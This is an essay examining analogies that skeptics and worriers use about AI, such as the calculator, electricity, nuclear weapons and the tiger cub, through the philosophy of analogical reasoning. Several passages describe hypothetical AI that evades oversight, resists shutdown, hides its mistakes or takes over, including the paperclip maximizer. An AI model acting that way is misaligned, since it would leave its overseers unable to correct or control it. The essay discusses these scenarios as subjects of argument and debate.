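# Comparing AI to the Calculator, Electricity, the Printing Press and the Parrot: What the Skeptics' Analogies Show

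## What are these comparisons, and what can a comparison be used to do?

People who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) threatens human control often compare it to the calculator, electricity, the printing press or the parrot. They use each comparison to support a different conclusion.

Nobody fears a calculator, though it beats any human at arithmetic, and people who compare AI to one conclude that AI itself is nothing to fear. Blair Fix, in Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023), writes that there is "no risk that your calculator will conquer the world" and that the same goes for AI models. Electricity reached almost every industry but took decades to do so, and people who compare AI to electricity expect large changes that arrive slowly. People cite the printing press to argue that societies adapt to technologies that once alarmed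 them. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, argues more generally that the history of technology is full of "apocalyptic warnings" and that the alarm about AI is overdone. A parrot can repeat a sentence without knowing what it means, and people who call a chatbot a parrot conclude that it also understands nothing of what it writes.

The AI in these comparisons is usually a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train it on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Whether a language model is a tool or an agent depends partly on how people set it up. A tool acts only when and as people use it, and has no aims of its own, while an agent chooses and carries out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. Someone who asks a model to translate a sentence is using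 it as a tool, much like a dictionary. The model becomes an agent when someone gives it access to a computer and tells it to find and fix the faults in a large program. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

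The dispute over losing control is mainly about agents. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Bengio and colleagues mean situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. This could happen if systems became able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. Experts differ widely on how likely that is. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes in its own summary that regaining control could be expensive or impossible.

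People reject the worry for different reasons. Lemire (2026), in *Fear Is Not an Argument*, allows that AI might soon kill everyone but calls the claim vague and unfalsifiable, and recalls the scare over the Year-2000 computer bug. Dawson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of AI?*, answers a warning from a former employee of the AI company Anthropic by arguing that new technology can benefit everyone. Others worry about different dangers. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, object that talk of extinction may distract from the harm AI does to society now, and Fix thinks the real danger is what people choose to do with their tools.

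### How common tool comparisons are

The public makes similar comparisons. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited 12,933 Americans through the survey platform Prolific between May 2023 and August 2024, about a thousand in each of twelve months. The samples closely matched the US population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. Each participant completed a sentence that began "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers removed answers that seemed to be written by ChatGPT, which left 11,790 metaphors. They used a program to group these by meaning, then merged the groups by hand into twenty.

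Tools, from calculators to Swiss Army knives, were the largest group, at 10% of the answers. Brains also made up 10%, and search engines 9%. Together with computers (7%) and libraries (5%), tools and search engines accounted for a little under a third of the answers, all of which likened AI to something that is idle until a person uses it. One participant came close to the parrot comparison, calling AI a computer that predicts the next word and has "no understanding". Assistants, at 8%, were the most common plainly human comparison.

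Human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Cheng and colleagues measured this by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a metaphor better than "it". Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The share of metaphors in the "tool" group showed no significant trend.

These figures show how Americans picture AI, but not whether that picture is accurate. The researchers asked participants how AI works, without mentioning control, and told them that accuracy mattered less than how they were thinking. They collected answers only until August 2024, when most people who had tried AI knew it as a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues do suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god", because they worry about people trusting AI too much.

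### How an argument from analogy works

A comparison becomes an argument when somebody uses it to reach a conclusion. The familiar thing is the source and the less familiar one the target. The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), gives the form as follows:

1. The source S is similar to the target T in certain known respects.
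2. S has some further property Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or something similar to Q.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. From these similarities, he thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they too had living inhabitants.

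*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. That a chatbot looks nothing like a calculator is therefore a poor objection to the calculator comparison. A better objection would have to address the relations, such as the one between each device and its user.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, devised a simple way to lay such an argument out in her book *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her plainest example, in which somebody who wonders whether there are humans on the Moon compares it with Earth. Both bodies are spherical. Known similarities like this make up the *positive analogy*. Earth has an atmosphere and the Moon has none, and known differences make up the *negative analogy*. Earth has humans, and the person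 does not yet know whether the Moon has any. Features of the source whose presence in the target is still an open question make up the *neutral analogy*, and the conclusion of the argument always comes from there. The same layout works for electricity and AI:

| Electricity (source) | AI (target) | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Has uses in nearly every industry | Has uses in nearly every industry | Positive |
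| Needed a new network of wires to each building | Reaches users over the existing internet | Negative |
| Took decades to change how most people worked | Not yet known | Neutral |

We can't judge how good the argument is from the table alone, or by counting its rows. Bartha shows why with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. Among swans, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Each thing has the relation to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and if it links a first thing to a second and the second to a third, it links the first to the third. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but we shouldn't expect congruent line segments to be found in groups too, because the similarities have nothing to do with that conclusion.

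Hesse's remedy was to require that the shared properties be causally related, within the source, to the one carried across, and that the target not be known to lack anything essential to the source. In her Moon example, the missing atmosphere counts against humans living there far more than the shared roundness counts in favour, because humans need air.

Bartha thinks the causal requirement is broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, among them its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracts the fluid, so Franklin suggested that it would attract lightning too. His argument was reasonable even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal.

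In place of Hesse's conditions Bartha proposes two, which he develops at length in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009):

- *Prior association.* Within the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared properties and the further property. The connection may be causal, statistical or mathematical, but the person making the argument has to state it.
- *Potential for generalization.* The person also needs some ground for supposing that a similar connection might exist in the target. Above all, source and target must not differ in any known way that would break the connection. Bartha calls such a difference a critical disanalogy.

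Someone who argues from electricity that AI will change work slowly must first explain what made electricity slow, to meet the first condition. One explanation is that factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their factories around them. To apply the second condition, we then ask whether firms must rebuild anything comparable before AI is of much use to them, and whether anything already known about AI removes the delay. The missing wires noted in the table matter much only if the wiring, rather than the rebuilding of factories, caused the delay.

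The conditions apply to each conclusion separately. A technology's usefulness across industries may be related to how long it takes to spread, but it has no obvious connection with whether a system will accept being switched off. Someone who uses the comparison with electricity to draw a conclusion about control needs a further argument, for example that slow change gives people time to build safeguards, and that argument needs its own support.

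### Illustration, hypothesis and evidence

A comparison such as "AI is like electricity" can be used as an *illustration*, a *hypothesis* or *evidence*. An illustration makes a claim about AI easier to grasp but gives no reason to believe it. A hypothesis proposes something about AI that people must then test on AI itself. A comparison used as evidence is meant to make a conclusion about AI more probable.

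A speaker might compare AI to electricity to illustrate how AI companies sell their product. Most firms buy access to models from a large supplier instead of building their own, much as they buy electricity from a power company. The comparison helps the listener understand this claim quickly, but the evidence for it is what firms actually do. The claim would be just as well supported without the comparison.

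An economist might use the same sentence as a hypothesis. Factories had to reorganise before electric motors paid off, so perhaps offices will have to reorganise before AI does. The hypothesis comes from the history of electricity, but the economist tests it with data on AI, comparing firms that have changed the way they work with firms that have only bought the software.

A commentator might also argue that electricity took decades to transform the economy, that AI likewise has uses everywhere, and that AI will therefore probably take decades too. Here the conclusion depends on the history of electricity, and this is the use of a comparison to which Bartha's two conditions apply in full.

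The history of science has clear cases of each of the last two uses. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which until then only morphine had done. Schaumann conjectured that it might share morphine's narcotic effects as well. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it was an effective painkiller, so the analogy was no longer needed as evidence. Archaeologists who found odd marks on the necks of ancient Moche pots in Peru could run no such test. They inferred the marks' purpose from potters in Peru today, who use similar marks to tell their pots apart in a shared kiln. In that case the analogy may be the only evidence anyone will ever have. Forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built are more like the archaeologists' case, at least until the systems exist and can be tested.

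The difference between a hypothesis and evidence corresponds roughly to two meanings of "plausible" that Bartha distinguishes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Calling an idea plausible can mean that there is enough reason to investigate it, with no claim about how likely it is, or that it has some degree of probability. Much confusion comes from establishing the first and then writing as if one had established the second. Franklin avoided this mistake. He asked whether lightning was probably like the electrical fluid in this respect too, and then wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

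Experiments can move a feature from the neutral analogy to either the positive or the negative analogy, so a comparison that works at first may still fail later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which matched real hydrogen atoms well but failed for atoms with more than one electron. Nineteenth-century physicists spent years looking for patterns in the light from atoms that would match the vibrations of tuning forks, but quantum theory eventually gave an entirely different explanation.

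Illustrations prove nothing, but they can still influence what people think. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people read about crime either as a virus infecting a city or as a beast preying on it. Those who read the virus version were more inclined to favour rehabilitation over punishment. Similarly, someone who often hears AI called a calculator may come to feel safe with it without ever hearing an argument that it is safe.

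It can still be reasonable to argue by analogy. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, points out that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people tend to use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better. AI is plainly one of those subjects, whether or not one is worried about it. Critics ask people who predict catastrophe by analogy to offer more than a likeness, and it is fair to ask the same of people who use analogies to predict that all will be well.

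### How to tell which use an author intends

Authors seldom say which use they have in mind, but readers can usually tell from what they infer. If they infer nothing from the comparison, it is an illustration. If they draw from it a question and a way to answer it, it is a hypothesis. If they follow it with "so" or "therefore" and a prediction or a piece of advice, it is probably being used as evidence. Some authors do say how much they are claiming. Charles Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with the breeding of domestic animals and plants, together with what he knew of the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". He claimed only a little evidence for natural selection and proposed it mainly as a hypothesis, to be tested by whether it explained the facts.

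A second check is to delete the comparison and read the argument again. If the argument is as strong as before, the comparison was only an illustration. If the conclusion has lost any support, the comparison was serving as evidence, even if the author would deny it. A comparison used to suggest a hypothesis falls in between, because the idea may never have occurred to anyone without it, but the comparison is no longer needed once somebody has tested the idea.

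Fix's essay uses the calculator comparison both as an illustration and as evidence. The sentence near the end about the calculator that will not conquer the world is an illustration. By then Fix has argued at length that AI systems cannot feed, repair or reproduce themselves and would stop within seconds if people cut the power. Whether or not that argument is right, it does not depend on the calculator. Near the beginning, Fix observes that few people think calculators endanger humanity, and asks why there is such a fuss about "the souped-up calculators we call 'AI'". That passage has no argument without the calculator, so the comparison serves as evidence there. A reader may fairly ask what makes calculators safe, and whether AI agents have it too.

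## What do critics demand of comparisons that predict catastrophe?

People who warn about AI rely on comparisons too. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, compared today's AI to a tiger cub in a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post. He said the cub is cuddly, but its owner had better be sure it will never want to kill anyone when it grows up. He added that tigers are born with dangerous instincts, and that nobody knows whether people can build AI that does not want to take over. Others compare AI to an alien species, an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon. A comparison is a *catastrophe analogy* when someone uses it to argue that advanced AI could escape human control or cause a disaster.

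Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, lists ten comparisons of this sort. One comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that building advanced AI is a little like inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves. Barnett objects that people mistake these comparisons for arguments, and that speakers often intend them that way. According to Barnett, listeners come away with a detailed picture of how future AI will behave, as if it came from a credible model, when no such model exists.

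Barnett also suspects that people choose comparisons for the feelings they evoke. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison of AI to a baby chimpanzee, which may grow up to tear its owner's face off however carefully the owner raised it. Barnett asks why the comparison uses a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. A single example can establish a possibility, so the chimpanzee shows that AI *could* have aims its makers did not want. To show that this is likely, Cotra would need reason to think that AI resembles chimpanzees more than dogs in the respect that matters. Someone who used the golden retriever to argue that AI will be friendly would need the same kind of reason.

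Barnett accepts analogies as illustrations, which explain a new concept or convey how the speaker pictures something. A comparison may also serve as one example in a *reference class*, the group of past cases used to predict a new one. Anyone using a comparison this way has to look for all the relevant cases, including those that count against the prediction, and work out how often the outcome occurred. For example, someone arguing from hand-raised animals would have to count dogs as well as chimpanzees.

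People who worry about AI already apply this kind of scrutiny to reassuring comparisons. Barnett observes that they reject "it's like a toaster" and "it's like Google Maps", and can explain why. Cotra objected that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote the code that makes it do so, while nobody produces modern AI systems that way. Barnett agrees that Google Maps is a bad analogy and asks worried people to judge their own analogies as strictly. In the comments, Barnett added that most well-informed optimists don't think AI is like Google Maps, so refuting that comparison does not answer their arguments.

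### How much weight an analogy can bear

Barnett advised people to largely stop relying on analogies and to argue from concrete evidence and detailed models. Several readers thought this was too much to ask. One proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people may argue by analogy but everyone should treat analogies as low-tier evidence, below models and reference classes. A model here means an account of the mechanism, such as how a particular way of training might reward a system for hiding its mistakes. The same reader thought it fair to answer one analogy with another, as long as both sides then examine where each comparison holds and fails.

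Under this rule, a comparison with electricity cannot outweigh data on how fast firms are adopting AI, and a comparison with tigers cannot outweigh tests of whether AI systems resist being shut down.

Such data and tests do not always exist. Another reader pointed out that the dispute is about AI that nobody has built yet, so it is unclear what a more direct argument would look like. The reader added that when Barnett called an optimistic forecast a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", the phrase hid the reasoning behind it, whereas an analogy at least shows what the argument is. A third reader noticed that the forecast itself contained an analogy. It described AIs as "born directly into our society" and mixing with us constantly, which sounds comforting mainly because it brings children to mind. Barnett answered that the passage was deliberately evocative and not an argument,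 and added a note to the essay saying so.

According to one reply, reassuring arguments should face a higher standard than alarming ones, because wrongly believing that AI is dangerous would lose people time and many of its benefits, while wrongly believing that it is safe could kill everyone. That is a good reason to take precautions on weak evidence, but it does not make the evidence stronger.

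### Comparing one aspect at a time

Only a critical disanalogy, in Bartha's sense, counts against an argument from analogy. One of Barnett's readers imagined a pedant missing this point by hearing a language model compared to a mattress and objecting that nobody can sleep on a language model. For the same reason, asking what AI resembles most overall is of little use.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak had made a similar argument in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023). He distrusts articles that call AI nothing new because it is just like something familiar, and equally those that predict a certain outcome because AI is just like something else. He thinks modern AI is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to predict it from a single metaphor. He still accepts narrower statements, such as "This aspect of AI is like X".

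A comparison can also be clear even if what it describes is unlikely. In the "paperclip maximizer" thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything it can reach, including people. Barak quite likes the thought experiment because it conveys the scenario well, but finds the scenario unlikely. Barak expects highly intelligent systems to have several competing goals and to pursue none of them fanatically. Someone who disagrees would need an argument about how AI systems come to have goals, which the thought experiment doesn't provide.

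Barak also proposes a metaphor, that neural networks learn more like people than like statistical methods, and treats it just as carefully. People learn best when they start with easy material, so the metaphor suggests that AI models should benefit greatly from doing the same. As of 2023, Barak had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do. Barak still stands by the metaphor, but warns against assuming that everything true of human learners is also true of AI models.

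### The case against the nuclear comparison

According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, experts and officials regularly compare the arrival of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks) to that of the atomic bomb. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject a closely related comparison in their essay *AGI is not a milestone*, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center summarised in May 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks.

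Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the atomic bomb made sense as a goal because its success was observable and its impact was immediate. Once it exploded, nobody could doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the bomb helped to end the Second World War quickly and then reordered world politics. They expect AGI to have neither property. They say that no particular level of ability marks its arrival, and cite the reception of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Some prominent commentators called o3 a kind of AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement at best. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that businesses and institutions will need decades to absorb AI, as they did with earlier *general-purpose technologies*, those with uses across the whole economy. They conclude that a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would be a mistake, since nobody could tell when it had reached its goal or how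 much more to spend.

Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that the nuclear analogy "reliably generates what we consider to be incorrect predictions and counterproductive recommendations". This judges the analogy by its conclusions, which is reasonable where the outcome is known, and they have one such case. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised analysts by catching up with American developers quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the analysts had been thinking of AI as something like the nuclear bomb, which is hard to copy.

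But most of the predictions they have in mind are about the future effects of AGI. They consider those predictions incorrect because they already expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that expectation, and a reader who agrees with the paper has no reason to count the predictions as evidence against the analogy. The point about observability is stronger because anyone can check it against the reception of o3 without first accepting a forecast.

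Hatz (2025) defends the comparison in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Hatz found several uses for the analogy that do not require the two technologies to be closely alike. Theories of deterrence give researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states. Past failures serve as warnings. For example, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy, so the philosopher Toby Ord argues against counting on secrecy to keep rivals far behind and leaving safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. The 1940s plans for international control of atomic energy make equally bold proposals for AI easier to discuss.

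These uses are compatible with what the critics demand. Most take a hypothesis from nuclear history, and none is evidence that AI will escape human control.

### Five questions

These criticisms and Bartha's two conditions yield five questions to ask of any comparison, whether alarming or reassuring. A simple argument from *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* illustrates them: AI might do more harm than good, like cigarettes, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI.

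1. *What exactly is the conclusion?* Here it is that governments should regulate AI. The argument leaves open whether they should tax it, license it or put warnings on it.
2. *Which shared property carries the conclusion?* It is the chance of doing more harm than good. Large companies sell both products, but the argument does not depend on that.
3. *Why does that property produce the result in the source?* Governments restricted cigarettes after researchers had shown that smoking kills. If it took proven harm to bring about regulation, then possible harm may not be enough.
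4. *Can we check that AI has the property without assuming the conclusion?* We can, by collecting evidence of harms and benefits. Someone who argued that AI must be harmful because it needs regulating would be *begging the question*, that is, using as a premise the very thing the argument is supposed to establish.
5. *Which differences matter?* AI has many valuable uses and cigarettes have few, which affects how strict the rules should be. That people smoke cigarettes and do not smoke AI affects nothing.

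### The nuclear comparison as a worked example

People draw different conclusions from the nuclear comparison. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the export of advanced chips to China "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark why, in that case, private firms should be building AI when American law forbids them to build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that turns out cars, scooters and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide what may leave the factory.

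The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner had already reached the conclusion that Thompson was pressing on Clark. He wrote in 2024 that letting a start-up develop superintelligence was as absurd as letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb would have been. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation as a whole. Governments banned or regulated particular weapons that came out of the Industrial Revolution, but they did not take over every factory. Patel adds that several companies can build advanced AI, so a government that falls out with one can turn to another.

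Each conclusion needs a different shared property, and a different disanalogy threatens it:

| Conclusion | Shared property it needs | Difference that threatens it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival powers should be able to agree on limits (Hinton) | Everyone loses if the worst happens | Nothing like Hiroshima has shown leaders the danger |
| The US should not sell advanced chips to China (Amodei) | A rival could do great harm with what it buys | The chips also have many ordinary uses |
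| Private firms should not be left in charge (Aschenbrenner) | Whoever builds it gains enormous power | AI has uses throughout the economy, and several firms can build it |
| A government should launch a Manhattan Project for AGI | There is a recognisable goal with an immediate payoff | No clear threshold marks the arrival of AGI |

Hinton's argument is short enough to test against all five questions. "If there's a nuclear war, we all lose," Hinton told CNN, according to BigDATAwire's *AI Threat Like Nuclear Weapons, Hinton Says* (2023), and he said the same of AI taking over. He concluded that the United States and China should therefore be able to reach an agreement. This is a modest claim, since he did not think anyone could stop the research. His argument depends on the loss being shared, not on the bomb's explosive power. In PBS's *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies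 pose to society*, he likewise calls a takeover a threat to the Chinese, the Americans and the Europeans.

Shared loss did help produce nuclear agreements, but not by itself. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came more than twenty years later. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who explain that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from keeping the bomb out of other hands. So the rivals agreed because both recognised a danger that neither could hope to escape by getting ahead.

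Whether AI has the property depends on what one wants to prove. To argue for cooperation against a takeover, Hinton needs only the premise that Americans and Chinese would both lose if AI took control from humanity, which most people would grant. But that premise does not show that a takeover can happen, and anyone who cites the comparison as evidence that AI will escape control assumes what they are trying to prove. That claim needs evidence from AI itself, such as tests of whether agents evade oversight.

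The same holds for the one-sentence statement of 2023 in which hundreds of AI researchers and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no argument that AI resembles nuclear weapons. *Today’s AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns against reading that comparison into it, because equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

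Several differences between AI and nuclear weapons affect whether an agreement is possible. After Hiroshima, every government knew what the bomb could do, while many of the scholars in Hatz's review find no such consensus about AI. Nuclear war usually requires someone to decide to launch, and the threat of retaliation can deter that person. But a developer might lose control of an AI system they sincerely believe is safe, and threats do little to prevent such accidents.

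Another problem is checking that the other side keeps its word, which Hinton admits is very hard. Klyman and Piliero (2024) explain in *AI and the A-bomb* why this was easier with nuclear weapons. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, and a country can run a power station without the steps needed to make a bomb. AI has no comparable line between peaceful and harmful systems, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Governments also do not control most of the work. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. But advanced AI needs specialised chips, much as a bomb needs uranium or plutonium. Baker, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, thinks that inspectors tracking the chips might reduce the problem to a size that nuclear inspectors have managed before.

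Another difference Klyman and Piliero list is that AI can resemble human intelligence. That might matter a great deal to whether AI could deceive its operators, but it has no obvious bearing on whether two governments can sign a treaty.

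## Is a language model like a calculator?

People compare language models to calculators to explain what chatbots are good for, to reassure schools, or to argue that AI is no more dangerous than other devices.

### "A calculator for words"

The software developer Simon Willison wrote *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* (2023) to stop people from treating chatbots as search engines. A language model will answer almost any question, but it keeps only an approximate record of the text it learned from and may invent what is missing. Willison pointed out that one small model, LLaMA 7B, fits in a 3.9-gigabyte file, which is too small to hold an accurate answer to every question.

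Willison suggested thinking of a model as "a calculator for words". Just as people type numbers into a calculator, they can paste a text into a chatbot and ask it to summarise the text, list the facts in it, reword it or suggest a title.

Willison's calculator comparison is a good illustration. The advice depends on how language models work, so it would be just as sound without the comparison. Willison drew no conclusion from the comparison about whether AI is safe.

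Willison also mentioned a flaw in the comparison that the writer Andy Baio had noticed. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, while a chatbot words its reply a little differently each time because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness, which makes the answers more repeatable but not more correct.

A more serious difference is that a sum has one right answer, which anyone can check by working it out another way, but a summary has many acceptable versions. A bad summary can leave out the only sentence that mattered, and the reader can discover this only by reading the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. Language models can also make things up when they are given the facts. Willison had caught both Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard adding made-up details to answers that should have come entirely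 from their own search results.

*The Mirror and the Black Box* (2026) warns that a metaphor can also lead people to trust AI too much. "Calculator" could have this effect because most people have never caught a calculator making a mistake, although Willison was telling people to check what a chatbot writes.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same phrase two months later to make a different point, about education. The Japan Times (2023) reported that he told students at Keio University in Tokyo that ChatGPT was "sort of like a calculator for words". He expected that take-home essays would probably never be the same again, and that schools would have to change how they teach and evaluate students.

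### Did calculators harm pupils' mathematics?

Altman had made the argument about schools earlier in 2023. By then, Gizmodo reported, school districts in New York, Los Angeles and Seattle had banned ChatGPT. Relevant quotes him as saying that "we adapted to calculators" and changed what mathematics classes tested, and that AI is "a more extreme version of that". He claimed only that schools can adapt, not that pupils would be fine if schools changed nothing.

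A cruder version of the argument, which leaves out the adapting, is that teachers feared calculators and pupils turned out fine, so pupils will be fine with AI too. This version depends on how calculators affected pupils, which researchers have studied for decades.

Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 research reports in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (1986). In almost every grade, average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching improved their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills, perhaps because pupils of that age are still learning written arithmetic.

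Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies in a later meta-analysis in the same journal. Pupils got better at carrying out operations and solving problems when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. When they used calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, though Ellington found no case in which calculators had hindered the development of skills. In both meta-analyses, pupils who used calculators had a better attitude towards mathematics.

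This is a good record, but it comes from classrooms where teachers went on teaching mathematics. Hembree and Dessart's main finding is about calculators used together with traditional instruction, so it doesn't support giving pupils a machine without teaching them.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested something close to that with AI in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam on the same material without any help.

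The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to different kinds of help during the practice. Some classes had only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chat window for OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The researchers also gave it the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes for that problem.

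| Help during practice | Practice score, compared with textbooks only | Exam score, compared with textbooks only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with GPT Base often just asked it for the answer, and they did not notice that they had learned less. GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm. Its pupils more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than those who had practised from a book.

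The experiment covered only a few weeks of mathematics at one school, and the AI it used is now old. GPT Base got only about half of the problems right, and current models would do far better. But more accurate answers might not help pupils in the exam. Copying a correct answer gives a pupil no more practice than copying a wrong one, and may make it more tempting to copy the next.

The research on calculators and the experiment with AI therefore agree more than the cruder argument suggests, because in both the outcome depended on how pupils used the machine. If calculators were harmless only under certain conditions, the most anyone can infer is that AI may be harmless under similar conditions. We can't tell from the history of calculators whether a particular school meets those conditions.

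The conditions are also harder to meet with a chatbot because it can do more of a pupil's work than a calculator can. A pupil using a calculator to work out when two trains will meet must still decide what to add and what to divide. A chatbot can read the problem, choose the method, do the working and write out the explanation. When calculators took over long division, teachers could test more of the reasoning around it. It is less clear what part of the homework AI would leave for the pupil, in history and English as well as in maths.

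The comparison therefore fails, on the third of the five questions, as evidence that pupils will be fine. The good result came from calculators combined with teaching, and the argument leaves out the teaching. The comparison has still been useful as a hypothesis. It suggests that AI will do little harm where pupils still have to do the thinking, and that researchers should measure what pupils can do once the AI is taken away. Bastani and colleagues measured this, and their results are now better evidence about AI in schools than the comparison with calculators.

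OpenAI's advice has moved in this direction. Altman said in February 2026 that "we absolutely have to still teach our kids to learn and to think", according to Business Today (2026). In a back-to-school report that August, OpenAI (2026) recommended that pupils get help from AI in "teacher-guided experiences". These are a company's positions, not findings about learning, but they include the condition the cruder argument leaves out.

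Even if calculators had a perfect record in schools, that would show only that people can use a machine without losing a skill. It would not show that people can keep control of a language model, because nobody worried that a calculator would resist being switched off.

### Is AI as harmless as a calculator or a pen?

Blair Fix's question about "souped-up calculators" is relevant to the control of AI. The calculator is a good counterexample to the crude argument that any machine that outperforms people at a mental task must endanger them. But the worry about control is mainly about agents, and a calculator is not an agent.

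A basic calculator is safe probably because it can do only a few things, all of which its engineers chose. It does one of them when somebody presses a key, shows the result and stops. Its inability to feel or understand anything is probably not what makes it safe, since a runaway lorry doesn't understand anything either and is still dangerous.

Language models differ from calculators even at arithmetic. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* reports how two sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did on three-digit subtraction. The version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got 9.2% of the answers right, and the version with 175 billion got 94.2%. Nobody had programmed either to subtract. An engineer can list everything a calculator does from its design, but the developers of a language model have to test it to find out what it can do, and they may not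 think of the right test.

The length of the task matters even more. Someone who mistypes a sum sees a strange result and starts again. An agent looking for bugs in a large program may read files, run commands and rewrite code for hours before anyone looks at its work. An early mistake can affect hundreds of later steps, some of which, such as deleting a file or sending an email, may be hard to undo.

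Each of these steps is still only arithmetic on a chip, but so is each step an aircraft's autopilot takes. Whether a system is safe depends on what its calculations control, so the safety of pocket calculators is no reason to certify an autopilot.

The calculator argument is therefore reasonable for a chatbot that summarises a pasted text and has no access to anything else. Applying it to agents means assuming that they will stay as passive as a calculator, which is the point in dispute. The investor Marc Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster has the same problem.

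Other people compare AI to harmless devices to make a point about regulation. The best-known example is a joke posted on Twitter by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta. In it, an engineer invents the ballpoint pen. People on Twitter want to ban it because someone could write propaganda or hate speech with it, and "doomers" call for a law. A pencil magnate agrees that pens are very dangerous and thinks the government should license pen makers.

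LeCun was making fun of the idea of restricting a technology because of what people might write with it, and of established companies that ask for rules that would keep out competitors. His joke doesn't address AI escaping human control, so it would be unfair to treat it as his answer to that worry.

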